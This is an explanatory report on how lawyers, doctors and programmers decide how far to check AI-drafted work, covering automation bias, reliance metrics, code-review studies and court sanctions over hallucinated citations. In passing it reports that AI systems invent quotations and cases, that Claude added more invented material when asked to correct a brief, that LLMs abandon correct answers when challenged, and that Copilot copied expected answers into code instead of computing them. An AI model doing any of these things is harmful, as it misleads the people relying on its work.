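# How expert users decide when to check AI work: evidence from law, medicine and programming

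## What does it mean to trust an AI system the right amount?

Lawyers, doctors and programmers now often work from drafts written by a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that produces answers, documents or code on request. Some of its output is hallucination, which is plausible material that is false or unsupported, such as a quotation that appears in no court judgment. The professional who signs the work is responsible for it, so they must decide how far to trust the draft and how much of it to check.

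In a Louisiana injury suit, the lawyer Paul Wilkins had the LLM Claude draft a brief, and a law clerk found invented quotations in it. Wilkins asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version, which contained more invented material, without reviewing it. Judge Jerry Edwards imposed a $1,000 sanction on him on 18 May 2026, according to *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

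### Trust and reliance

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, based on a person's belief about how far they can depend on a source. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the source's output, whatever the person believes about it.

The standard account of how trust relates to reliance comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review written with autopilots and factory controllers in mind. In this account, a person picks up information about a machine and forms beliefs about it. Those beliefs give rise to trust, which is an attitude, and trust contributes to an intention to use the machine. The person then uses it if circumstances allow, which they often do not. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more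 effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect what people do. Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance".

A professional may also rely on AI work without fully trusting it. Close to a deadline, they may use a draft they have doubts about because the alternative is to write it themselves. In the Louisiana case, the judge wrote that Wilkins had "blindly and solely trusted" Claude. The filing is evidence that he relied on it, but whether he trusted it is harder to establish, since he already knew that the first draft contained false quotations. He may have believed the corrections, or he may have been uneasy and filed anyway.

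### Doubting, checking and deciding

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on people who use AI to complete a task. It separates the path from answer to decision into three stages. The first is skepticism, which is recognising that an answer may be wrong or may need checking. The second is verification, which the paper splits into attempt and success because people can check an answer and still miss the error. The third is reliance, which is whether the answer affects what the person decides.

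Suppose a lawyer reads an AI-drafted brief and thinks one quotation looks too convenient. She opens the cited case in a legal database and sees that it exists and concerns the right subject. She closes it without searching for the quoted sentence, which is not there, so the false quotation goes to court even though she doubted it and checked the case. If she had searched for the sentence and found it missing, she would still have had to remove the quotation from the brief.

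A person can stop at any of these points. For example, they can distrust an answer and still use it. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which Liu and colleagues planted plausible misinformation in an LLM's responses and logged how 77 people used the LLM for quizzes, article summaries and trip plans. One habit that distinguished heavily reliant users was accepting the misinformation despite hesitating over it. People also reject answers out of general suspicion, without having found anything wrong with them.

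In this field, verification means comparing a claim with something independent of its source. The Louisiana clerk's review of the first draft did this successfully, but asking Claude to repair its own quotations is not verification. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, 2024), a research synthesis from Microsoft, reports that LLMs often apologise and change their answers when a user challenges them, even when the original answer was right. A revised answer is therefore weak evidence about which version is correct.

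Few experiments observe the intermediate steps of skepticism and verification. Blanchard and colleagues classify all 18 studies they tabulate as examining reliance, but only six as examining verification and two as examining skepticism. Researchers mostly infer these steps from the final decision, which makes it hard to explain why a remedy fails. When a general warning has little effect, as in several of the studies reviewed, participants may have ignored it, or they may have checked the AI's work and found no errors.

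### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting wrong AI output, and under-reliance means rejecting correct output. Both are rates, and each needs its own denominator. The invented figures below follow the two-by-two layout that Passi and colleagues use. An expert receives 100 AI answers, 80 right and 20 wrong.

| | Expert accepts | Expert rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer is right | 76 | 4 | 80 |
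| AI answer is wrong | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

The expert accepts 12 of the 20 wrong answers, so over-reliance is 60%. The expert rejects 4 of the 80 right answers, so under-reliance is 5%. The overall acceptance rate is 88%, which is not enough to calculate either of the other figures. An expert who accepted all 80 right answers and 8 wrong ones would also accept 88% overall, with over-reliance of 40% and no under-reliance. An expert who accepted 68 right answers and all 20 wrong ones would have the same acceptance rate, with over-reliance of 100%.

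The acceptance rate also depends on how accurate the AI is, even if the expert's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stays the same. If *p* is the share of AI answers that are right, the expert in the table accepts 0.95*p* + 0.60(1 − *p*) of them. That is 88% when *p* is 0.80, and about 93% if a better model raises *p* to 0.95. A rising acceptance rate may therefore reflect a better tool, a less careful user, or both.

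Of the 88 answers the expert accepts, 12 are wrong, an error rate of about 14%. This is easy to confuse with the over-reliance rate of 60%, which describes only what the expert does when the AI is wrong. The error rate in accepted answers depends on the quality of the AI as well as on the expert.

The table assumes that somebody knows which answers are right, and that each answer is wholly right or wholly wrong. Passi and colleagues point out that both assumptions often fail for systems that write text. The Louisiana brief is an example. The judge first listed its faults in *Herbert Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers LLC* (Edwards, 2026). One quotation from a real case had "policy" where the original has "purpose". Another had one wrong word and a page number off by one. Others were phrases or whole sentences that did not appear in the cited opinion. A researcher scoring the brief would have to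 decide whether a near-miss counts as wrong. A court will count it as wrong, though the legal point may survive.

Another difficulty is that a count of accepted errors measures harm, and only indirectly measures poor judgement. Passi and colleagues cite Fok and Weld's example of a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and follows the AI, and the AI is wrong, this counts as over-reliance in the table, though most people would say the decision was sensible. Fok and Weld call the table's approach outcome-graded. They contrast it with a strategy-graded approach, in which the decision is judged by whether the AI was likely to do better than the person on that kind of task.

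### Automation bias

Psychologists studied the problem in aircraft before they studied it in chatbots. By the 1990s, cockpit computers were calculating fuel-efficient routes, navigating and diagnosing faults. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) asked pilots used to computerised cockpits to fly airline-type scenarios in which relying on the automation could lead them into error. They used the term automation bias for errors people make when they treat automated cues as a shortcut instead of looking for information themselves.

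Automation bias takes two forms. In a commission error, a person follows the system's wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured both in a simplified flight simulation. Eighty undergraduates kept a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six. The students knew the aid could make mistakes and the gauges and map were always accurate, so checking took only a glance at another part of the screen.

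Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, or about two thirds. Only one student followed none, and 23% followed all six. Students with the aid still did better over the full 100 events, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68, but the aid introduced errors that they would otherwise have rarely made. These were students in a laboratory with little to lose, so the size of the effect may not carry over to surgeons or litigators.

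Attention explains part of the pattern. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that people become complacent about automation when they have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Skitka's students, who held a joystick throughout, were in that position, as is a doctor between patients.

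Both forms also occur in office work. *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (Spinellis, 2026) gives an example of each from programming. Accepting a routine that duplicates existing code is a commission error, and failing to notice a missing test is an omission error. Omission errors are harder to catch by reading. A reviewer can look up every case cited in a draft brief and still miss an adverse precedent that the brief leaves out. The acceptance table above has no cell for omission errors because it covers only the answers that the AI gave.

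### Calibrated trust

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and it leads to misuse. They cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Distrust is trust that falls short of the system's capabilities, and it leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

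An expert can trust a system the right amount on average and still misjudge it on particular tasks. Suppose the 100 answers in the table are 60 document summaries, 58 of them right, and 40 case citations, 22 of them right. An expert who gives every answer an 80% chance of being right has the average exactly, but is too suspicious of the summaries, which are right 97% of the time, and far too confident in the citations, which are right 55% of the time. In Lee and See's terms, this trust lacks functional specificity, because it attaches to the whole system rather than to its separate functions. They add temporal specificity, meaning that trust should follow changes in capability over time, and resolution, meaning that a large difference in capability should produce a large difference in trust.

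To trust a system the right amount, a user needs information about it, which Lee and See sort into performance (what the system has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Performance is the easiest of these to observe in an LLM, but it can mislead. The same prompt can produce different output, as Passi and colleagues note, so one good answer from an LLM is weaker evidence that the next will be good than it would be with a calculator.

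### Why trust ratings are a poor measure of checking

The easiest way to study whether users trust an AI system the right amount is to ask them how much they trust it. But a rating summarises a general impression, while users check work one item at a time. A lawyer's score of four out of five, for example, doesn't show which quotations in a brief the lawyer looked up. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of the measures in use, also distinguishes broad trust from case-by-case reliance.

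Skitka's students show how far trust and reliance can differ. Afterwards they estimated that the aid's instructions had been right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Lee and See's definition counts this as distrust, yet the students had followed most of the aid's wrong instructions. Lee and See report a similar mismatch from Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993). In one condition, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected only 18.7%.

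For chatbots, the most direct test is a survey of 153 frequent users in Pyae's *Verification Without Distrust* (2026). About 37% agreed that they generally trusted the chatbot's answers, and 67% that they double-checked before acting. The correlation between the two was .01, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 means a perfect linear decrease in checking as trust rises. When Pyae removed five people who had given the same response to every question, the correlation became −.12, with a 95% confidence interval from −.28 to +.04, so trusting users may have a weak tendency to check less. Even at −.28, trust would account for only about 8% of the variation in checking. Most respondents were students, and Pyae measured trust and checking with one self-report question each.

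Interviews suggest one reason why trust and reliance are only weakly linked. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, because social barriers made the experts harder to approach.

Trust ratings don't establish whether people will check an AI's work, even when the question mentions checking. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 63 people tried an AI tool for literature reviews and rated their trust in its reports "without additional human checking", and 22 gave a high rating. The researchers did not conclude that those 22 would skip the checks, because a rating measures an attitude and some participants may have thought the question referred to checks beyond those the tool already required.

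Researchers who study checking therefore have to observe it. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) recorded the errors participants flagged in an AI's reasoning separately from their trust ratings. Blanchard and colleagues suggest recording whether people open a source or revise an answer. Chat logs are more plentiful but incomplete. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cautions that they preserve what users write next but omit most of their beliefs and later decisions. A log of Wilkins's session would show his request for corrections but not whether anyone then opened the cases.

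## Do experts check AI work less than they would check a junior colleague's?

Studies comparing how experts check AI and human work, nearly all of them about programmers, do not support the idea that experts let through AI work they would have sent back to a junior, though a case like the Louisiana brief can suggest it. Programmers say they are more cautious with code from an AI than with code from a person. Researchers who recorded what reviewers do found smaller differences, some towards more caution with AI code and some towards less.

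The comparison also needs a baseline for how much supervisors check a junior's work. They check it selectively, and decide where to look partly from what they know about the junior.

### How supervisors decide what to check

Professional rules mostly leave the amount of checking to the supervisor's judgement. Most US states base their rules for lawyers on the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Rule 5.1 requires a lawyer who supervises another lawyer to make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that the other lawyer follows the rules. Rule 5.3 places a similar duty on lawyers who supervise paralegals and other staff who are not lawyers. Under the official comments to Rule 5.3, supervisors should take into account that these staff have no legal training and do not face professional discipline. Neither rule requires a partner to look up every case an associate cites.

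An attending physician, who is responsible for the care trainees give in a teaching hospital, also adjusts supervision to the person. The attending may stand beside a new resident during a procedure, and a year later let the same resident do it alone and discuss it afterwards.

Programmers formally check each other's work by reviewing pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code, before the project merges them. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries what shapes their initial trust in a pull request by a human. The most common answer was the author's track record (77.9%), followed by familiarity with that part of the program (72.5%) and the author's general experience (59.6%).

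Knowing a junior colleague's track record and weak spots helps a supervisor decide how much to check and where. If an associate researches well but is careless with dates, the partner will check the dates. If the associate mentions being unsure whether a case is still good law, the partner will probably look at that case first.

Supervisors can also ask questions. When they need to verify difficult logic, 70.9% of Rahman and colleagues' respondents ask a human author for clarification, and 52.6% said they trust the author's reasoning. People therefore already accept a good deal of human work on trust, and a fair comparison with AI has to allow for that.

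Reviewing a junior colleague's work is partly teaching, which a reviewer has less reason to do for an AI. In *How Do Developers Use Code Suggestions in Pull Request Reviews?* (2025), contributors to software projects reported that reviewers are more likely to suggest specific code when a newcomer submits the change.

### Which of these cues AI output lacks or imitates

An AI tool has a track record, but the tool changes with each version. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 32.3% of respondents said the tool's reputation affects their initial trust in a pull request written mainly by AI, while 57.5% said the expertise of the person who prompted the tool does.

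A supervisor's sense of where people go wrong is also a poor guide to where an AI goes wrong. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 28 people, mostly students, to repair faulty Java code written by GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. In a program for managing a zoo, Copilot had given a lion feathers. In another, it had copied the expected answers to the sample problem into the code instead of calculating them. Participants found these errors baffling because a human programmer would not have made them. Several concluded that Copilot made fewer mistakes of detail than people do but more mistakes of logic. Models have improved much since then, so a reviewer who learned those weak spots in 2024 would now need to learn new ones.

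Other cues are present in AI output but are weaker evidence of care than they would be from a junior. An AI-authored pull request usually comes with a polished description, and often with tests. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on how reviewers decide which pull requests deserve their time, interprets such features through signalling theory. The theory is that people use things they can observe to judge qualities they cannot. When a junior writes a careful explanation and a good set of tests, the reviewer learns that the junior has thought about what could fail. An AI can produce both in seconds, whether or not anybody has thought about the problem.

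An AI is also harder to question than a junior colleague. One of Tang's participants remarked, "I can ask a human coder about their ideas", but did not know how Copilot arrived at its code. Current LLMs will answer questions about their work, but they tend to abandon right answers when challenged, as Passi and colleagues describe, so questioning them is less informative than questioning a junior. The reviewer can ask the person who prompted the AI, but that person may not understand the code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 70.9% of respondents would ask a human author for clarification, while 50.0% would ask the person who had prompted an AI.

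Accountability is the other large difference between an AI and a junior colleague. An associate has a licence and a reputation to lose, which gives the partner some reason to expect care. An AI has neither, and under the comments to Rule 5.3, a supervisor should allow for the lack of professional discipline. Code reviewers seem to feel this difference too, as 29.3% would stop reviewing an AI's change because nobody clearly owned it, compared with 14.6% for a human's change.

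Some software projects have written rules to restore the missing cues. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* describes a survey by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Of these policies, 78% allow AI-assisted contributions, 74% require a human to be involved and 51% require contributors to disclose AI use.

### Do people expect more of machines?

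Psychologists proposed well before LLMs that people judge machines and human advisers by different standards. In *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task* (2002), Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues ran experiments where students looked for a target in images with help from either an automated aid or a human. The students rated the automated aid more favourably, but they were more likely to disregard good advice from it than from the human.

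The researchers explained this by a "perfect automation schema", an expectation that machines make almost no mistakes. When a machine does make one, it stands out, and trust falls sharply. People expect a human adviser to be wrong now and then, so the same error reduces their trust less. In their research review, *Similarities and differences between human–human and human–automation trust*, Madhavan and Wiegmann (2007) made the related point that people expect a machine to behave consistently but expect a person to vary and adapt.

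This theory does not fit programmers' current attitudes to AI well. It predicts high initial trust, but only 15.5% of the respondents to *Plausible Is Not Enough* said their initial trust in AI-authored code was high or very high, against 52.7% for human-authored code. They may have seen too many AI errors to hold the schema, since 78.2% had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests. If so, the gap in trust should be widest among those who had reviewed the most, but it was slightly narrower among them (a correlation of −0.13). The correlation is weak, and people who dislike AI code may avoid reviewing it.

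The theory's other prediction, that trust collapses after an error, depends on the user noticing the error. A false alarm is obvious, but an invented quotation looks real until somebody searches for it, so a lawyer could use an unreliable tool for months without seeing anything to lower their trust.

### What programmers say they do

Rahman and colleagues asked each respondent matched questions about pull requests by humans and by AI, so each person's answers about the two can be compared. 61.1% said they require more evidence before approving AI-authored code than human-authored code, 27.6% said they require about the same, and 11.3% said they require less. The table shows the answers most relevant to checking.

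| | Human author | AI author |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approves mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approves mainly after reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would approve with a note if part of the change could not be verified in time | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Would block approval in that situation | 19.4% | 43.9% |
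| Runs or inspects tests to verify difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Rewrites some of the logic to verify it | 11.1% | 20.5% |

For difficult logic, respondents reported using an average of 2.90 ways to verify AI code and 3.03 to verify human code, a difference small enough to be chance. But with AI code, they rely less on explanations and spend relatively more of their time running the program themselves.

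They also use tests more but accept them less often as a reason to approve. A test can be useful without being enough to justify approval. Suppose a shop should subtract a discount before calculating tax, but an AI writes code that subtracts it afterwards. If the AI also writes the test, it may build the same mistake into the expected total, and the test will pass. The reviewer can still learn something about the code by running the test, but the result doesn't establish that the total is right.

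When asked what makes AI-written code changes harder to approve than human ones, 158 of 225 respondents described them as harder. Of those 158, 40.5% mentioned missing knowledge of the project, 29.1% mentioned code that looked right but was wrong, and 26.6% mentioned the size or number of the changes.

These volunteers were describing their own practice, and reviewers have reasons to present themselves as careful. The wording may also have led more of them to report checking AI code more strictly. For AI code only, the list of ways to verify logic included applying stricter scrutiny than to human code, and 50.9% chose it. But respondents readily admitted trusting human authors, so they were not simply claiming to check everything.

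The survey also did not compare AI with junior colleagues specifically. Its questions covered human authors in general, including trusted colleagues of many years. A reviewer who trusts AI code less than the average colleague's may still trust it more than a new hire's.

### What the records of code review contain

GitHub records comments and reviews, so researchers can study behaviour as well as opinion. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) analysed pull requests by AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps. They used the public dataset AIDev and looked at projects with at least 100 GitHub stars. Of 33,596 pull requests by agents, 61% had no recorded review.

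There are two reasons to be cautious about treating that figure as evidence of widespread neglect. A project's maintainer can read a change and merge it without leaving a comment, and Duma and colleagues have to count this as no review. The figure also lacks a human baseline. In projects with pull requests from both agents and humans, 29% of the agents' pull requests had no recorded review, compared with 35% of the humans'. In the remaining projects, about 74% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review. The 61% therefore depends heavily on which projects are in the sample.

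The counts for the shared projects are as follows, with percentages of all pull requests in each column.

| Recorded review | AI-authored | Human-authored |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,781 (28.9%) | 1,924 (34.5%) |
| By AI only | 3,939 (41.0%) | 1,932 (34.7%) |
| By humans and AI | 2,344 (24.4%) | 798 (14.3%) |
| By humans only | 552 (5.7%) | 920 (16.5%) |
| Total | 9,616 | 5,574 |

The two rows that involve humans add up to 30.1% for AI-authored pull requests and 30.8% for human-authored ones, so by this measure people were about equally likely to take part in review whoever wrote the code. But among pull requests that had any review, humans were the only reviewers for 8% of the AI-authored ones and 25% of the human-authored ones.

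On AI-authored pull requests, 26% of human comments were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human-authored ones. Excluding these instructions and messages to other automated systems, people left 4,164 comments on the AI-authored pull requests (0.43 per pull request) and 4,128 on the human-authored ones (0.74).

This is the best evidence in the data that people scrutinize AI work less, but it is not strong. A reviewer who tells an agent to fix a particular function may have read the code closely to find the fault. The remaining comments include brief messages like "done" and "thanks", some of which are probably replies from human authors rather than reviews. Reviewers also have less reason to write comments that teach an AI. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, respondents ranked writing feedback lower among their uses of time when the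 author was an AI. Duma and colleagues did not control for the size or difficulty of the changes.

Other records point the opposite way. Zhong and colleagues, cited by Rahman and colleagues, analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion with AI-written code than with human-written code. More rounds could mean closer attention, or code that needed more repair. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that studies using AIDev have reached opposite conclusions about review effort, depending on which agents, projects and cut-offs they included. The records do not establish that people review AI-written changes less often than human-written ones. It is harder to tell from comments whether people read AI-written changes less closely.

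### Experiments that change what reviewers believe about the author

Researchers can test this by keeping the code the same and changing only what reviewers believe about who wrote it. *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such experiment. Its 385 participants reviewed a set of code changes that included a suggested revision, labelled as coming from either a human or an AI, which they could accept or reject. The researchers also varied whether the code was simple or complex and whether the suggestion was correct.

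The label had no statistically supported effect on participants' decisions, but complexity did. Participants accepted wrong suggestions more often when the code was complex, and there was no statistical support for a difference in this effect between the two labels. A study of this size could miss a small difference between the labels, but the results count against the idea that reviewers become less careful whenever they learn that an AI wrote something.

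If AI tools lead people to submit larger or more complicated changes, the effect of complexity could cause reviewers to accept more mistakes even when they hold AI work to the same standard as human work. Whether AI-authored changes are larger is disputed, and *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* cites studies on both sides.

In a study with a different design, participants were somewhat prejudiced against AI. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, showed participants two patches for each of four security flaws and asked them to choose the better one. LLMs had written all the patches, and all passed the relevant tests. After each choice, the researchers falsely told the participant that a human had written one patch and an LLM the other, then let the participant choose again.

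The analysis covers 93 people. When the researchers said an LLM had written the patch a participant chose, participants switched to the other patch in 32 of 186 cases (17.2%). When they said a human had written it, participants switched in 12 of 186 (6.5%). The code had not changed. Most participants ignored the label, and over 70% of their written explanations did not mention it.

The difference came from the 79 students, who switched in 19.0% of cases under the LLM label and 6.3% under the human one. The 14 professionals switched in 2 of 28 cases under each label, but their sample is too small to show that experience removes the prejudice. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference between their two rates extends about 13 percentage points either side of zero, which just includes the 12.7-point gap found among students. The experiment measured which patch people preferred rather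 than how much they checked, and a person can switch to the "human" patch without checking either one again.

Tang's earlier experiment comes closer to measuring checking. All 28 participants repaired the same Copilot code, but the researchers told only half of them that Copilot had written it. Those who were told fixed 57.7% of the bugs, against 44.6% for the others, and reported more effort. Participants who were not told often failed to recognise the code as machine-written. This suggests that telling people code is AI-written can make them more careful. However, with 14 people in each group, the difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.042), and nobody was told that a human had written the code.

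Rahman and colleagues summarise an older study by Huang and colleagues that also found some wariness. Huang's team tracked the eye movements and brain activity of 37 students as they reviewed code. The students accepted pull requests slightly less often when they were labelled as machine-written. The machine was a repair tool that predates LLMs.

None of these four experiments found that people were less careful with code they believed came from an AI. However, all four tested people reviewing finished code. A programmer who has asked an AI for code and wants to move on is in a different position. Separate surveys cover how developers check code they requested themselves.

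### Medicine and law

In a medical experiment, *Do as AI say*, Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. Human experts had written all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated advice as lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it. But wrong advice made physicians' diagnoses less accurate whichever source they believed it came from.

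This resembles the pattern in programming, where reviewers express more doubt about AI but make similar decisions about AI and human work. However, the test used advice supplied with the case, whereas an attending reviewing a resident's work knows the resident and can question them.

For lawyers, the evidence is mostly court rulings about faulty filings. A judge who finds invented cases in a brief will usually ask how they got there, and the ruling may record that nobody looked them up, but it will rarely record how closely the same lawyer checks an associate's citations. A growing number of sanctions could therefore mean that lawyers check AI work less than they check juniors' work, or that they check both equally but AI invents cases far more often than an associate would.

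## Why do lawyers keep filing citations they have not checked?

Court records can show in detail how a particular false citation reached a judge, though not how often lawyers check AI work. A court can order lawyers to explain who wrote a filing, which tools they used and who reviewed it. Their answers suggest that too much trust in AI is only part of the reason lawyers file false citations. In two of the best-documented cases, lawyers trusted a colleague's research and filed it without knowing that an AI had produced it.

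### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, maintains a public database of court decisions about AI hallucinations. According to his *AI Hallucination Cases*, it covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use remained unconfirmed. The database held 2,334 cases in late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

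Most of these cases involve people representing themselves rather than lawyers. The legal data company Vaquill (2026) counted 1,492 US entries on 12 October, of which 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list of confirmed and suspected cases. His *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) put 64% of entries under people without a lawyer and 18% under lawyers and law firms. The rest were mixed or unclear.

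US entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 for 2026 when Vaquill counted them. But the database's quarterly totals, which include people without lawyers, fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376. Charlotin told Robert that better AI models were the main reason for the fall. The totals for recent quarters may still rise as Charlotin finds more decisions.

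Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 US cases involving lawyers, up to October 2025. Of the 129 firms and offices in those cases, 90% were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. This does not show that lawyers at small firms check less, because nobody knows what share of AI-assisted filings they produce.

### Why the count is not an error rate

The same problem affects every figure drawn from the database. A case enters the database only if an AI makes an error, the lawyer misses it, a judge or opponent notices it, and the court writes about it. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings lawyers checked properly, or how many false citations went unnoticed.

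Suppose lawyers receive 100,000 AI drafts that each contain a false citation. If they catch 99% of the errors and courts notice half of the rest, the database will show 500 cases. It will also show 500 if lawyers catch only 90% and courts notice 5% of the rest, even though lawyers would then let through ten times as many errors.

*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026), by the legal software company Clio, compares about 955 documented cases of AI hallucinations with the roughly 40 million US court cases filed since January 2023, a rate of about one in 42,000. This low rate is weak evidence of how carefully lawyers check AI work, because the 40 million include cases in which nobody used AI.

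### Signing a colleague's research

The problem became widely known through a passenger's lawsuit against an airline over a serving cart that struck his knee. Steven Schwartz did the passenger's legal work but was not admitted to practise in the federal court hearing the case, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filings. When the airline argued that the passenger had sued too late, Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a response, and it invented several cases.

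Judge P. Kevin Castel found in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) that LoDuca read the document for style but opened none of the cases and did not ask Schwartz about the research. LoDuca had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and relied on that when he signed the document under penalty of perjury.

The airline's lawyers then told the court they could not find most of the cases. LoDuca forwarded their reply to Schwartz without reading it, and Schwartz did not tell him what it said. When Castel ordered LoDuca to produce the decisions, LoDuca left that to Schwartz too, and signed the affidavit Schwartz prepared. LoDuca testified that it "never crossed my mind" that the cases were bogus. Each time, he assumed Schwartz had done the work properly.

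Schwartz did search for one of the cases, *Varghese*, and could not find it. Castel could not tell whether the search came before the first filing or only before the later affidavit. Either way, Schwartz had good evidence that something was wrong, but he supposed that the case might be unpublished or difficult to access.

A similar handover took place in 2025 between two larger firms. Trent Copeland, a lawyer at Ellis George, used AI tools to outline a brief in an insurance dispute. He sent the outline to lawyers at K&L Gates, who were working on the same case, and they put the research in it into the brief. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, Wilner (2025), a retired judge handling part of the dispute for the court, found that apparently nobody at either firm had checked the research. The K&L Gates lawyers did not know that Copeland had used AI, and they did not ask. About nine of the 27 citations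 were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited authorities did not exist.

Wilner admitted being persuaded, or at least intrigued, by the authorities in the brief, and found the problem only after looking them up to learn more. A judge less interested in the point might have relied on them.

Neither LoDuca nor the K&L Gates lawyers thought they were reviewing AI work. They accepted a colleague's research, as supervisors and co-counsel often do. That is fairly safe when the colleague found the cases in a law library or database, because the colleague has at least seen that they exist. It is much less safe when the cases came from an LLM, but a lawyer who doesn't know that cannot allow for it. A rule to check all AI output would not have helped these lawyers unless they had also asked where the research came from.

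### Editing an AI draft

Steven Howe knew he was working from an AI draft. He was the court-appointed lawyer for a man appealing a sentence that had been lengthened for a leading role in drug trafficking. According to the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), a member of Howe's staff uploaded documents from the lower court to CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal research service Westlaw. CoCounsel wrote the first draft of a brief, and Howe spent six hours adding to it. He used the same process for a second brief.

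The appeal judges first became suspicious because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found three quotations that did not appear in the cited sources, although the sources were all real. The brief also claimed that the court had reversed a similar sentence increase in an earlier case, *Washington*, when it had upheld it.

Howe accepted that he had not adequately verified the draft. The judges also criticised him for relying on staff, rather than a lawyer, to supervise the AI's work. But Howe had worked on the text a lot himself. A lawyer can spend six hours improving a draft's argument and wording without checking any of it against the sources.

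### Firms with policies and reviewers

Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's best-known law firms, had safeguards that a solo lawyer would lack. Yet the emergency motion it filed on 9 April 2026 in the US bankruptcy case of Prince Global Holdings contained inaccurate citations and misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, according to Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*.

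Opposing lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner spotted the errors in Sullivan & Cromwell's filing, according to Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency Please Don't Sanction Us For All These* (2026) reports that the partner Andrew Dietderich learned of them on a Thursday and wrote to the judge that Saturday. The firm had policies and training on AI. It admitted in the letter that its standard review process had missed the errors, according to Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors*.

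Dietderich's letter was an apology rather than sworn testimony, so it is weaker evidence about individual behaviour than the findings in the other three cases. The reviewers may have skipped the citations, or each may have expected someone else to check them. The firm responded more thoroughly than many others. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026) reports that the firm reviewed all its filings in the matter again and found no other errors it believed came from AI.

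### Correcting only the errors that someone points out

Other lawyers checked little even after learning of a false citation. When Wilner asked the K&L Gates lawyers about two citations, they removed those two and refiled the brief the same day, with about half a dozen AI errors still in it. An associate thanked Wilner for catching the errors and said the citations had been "addressed and updated". Wilner considered the second filing perhaps the worst part of the affair.

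Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in a filing did not exist, then removed the quotation marks but left in the inaccurate account of the cases. This lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York appeal in which a lawyer cited many invented cases after hearing of the problem, then told the court that 90% of the citations were accurate. Wilkins, who asked Claude to repair the Louisiana brief, also filed a correction without checking it.

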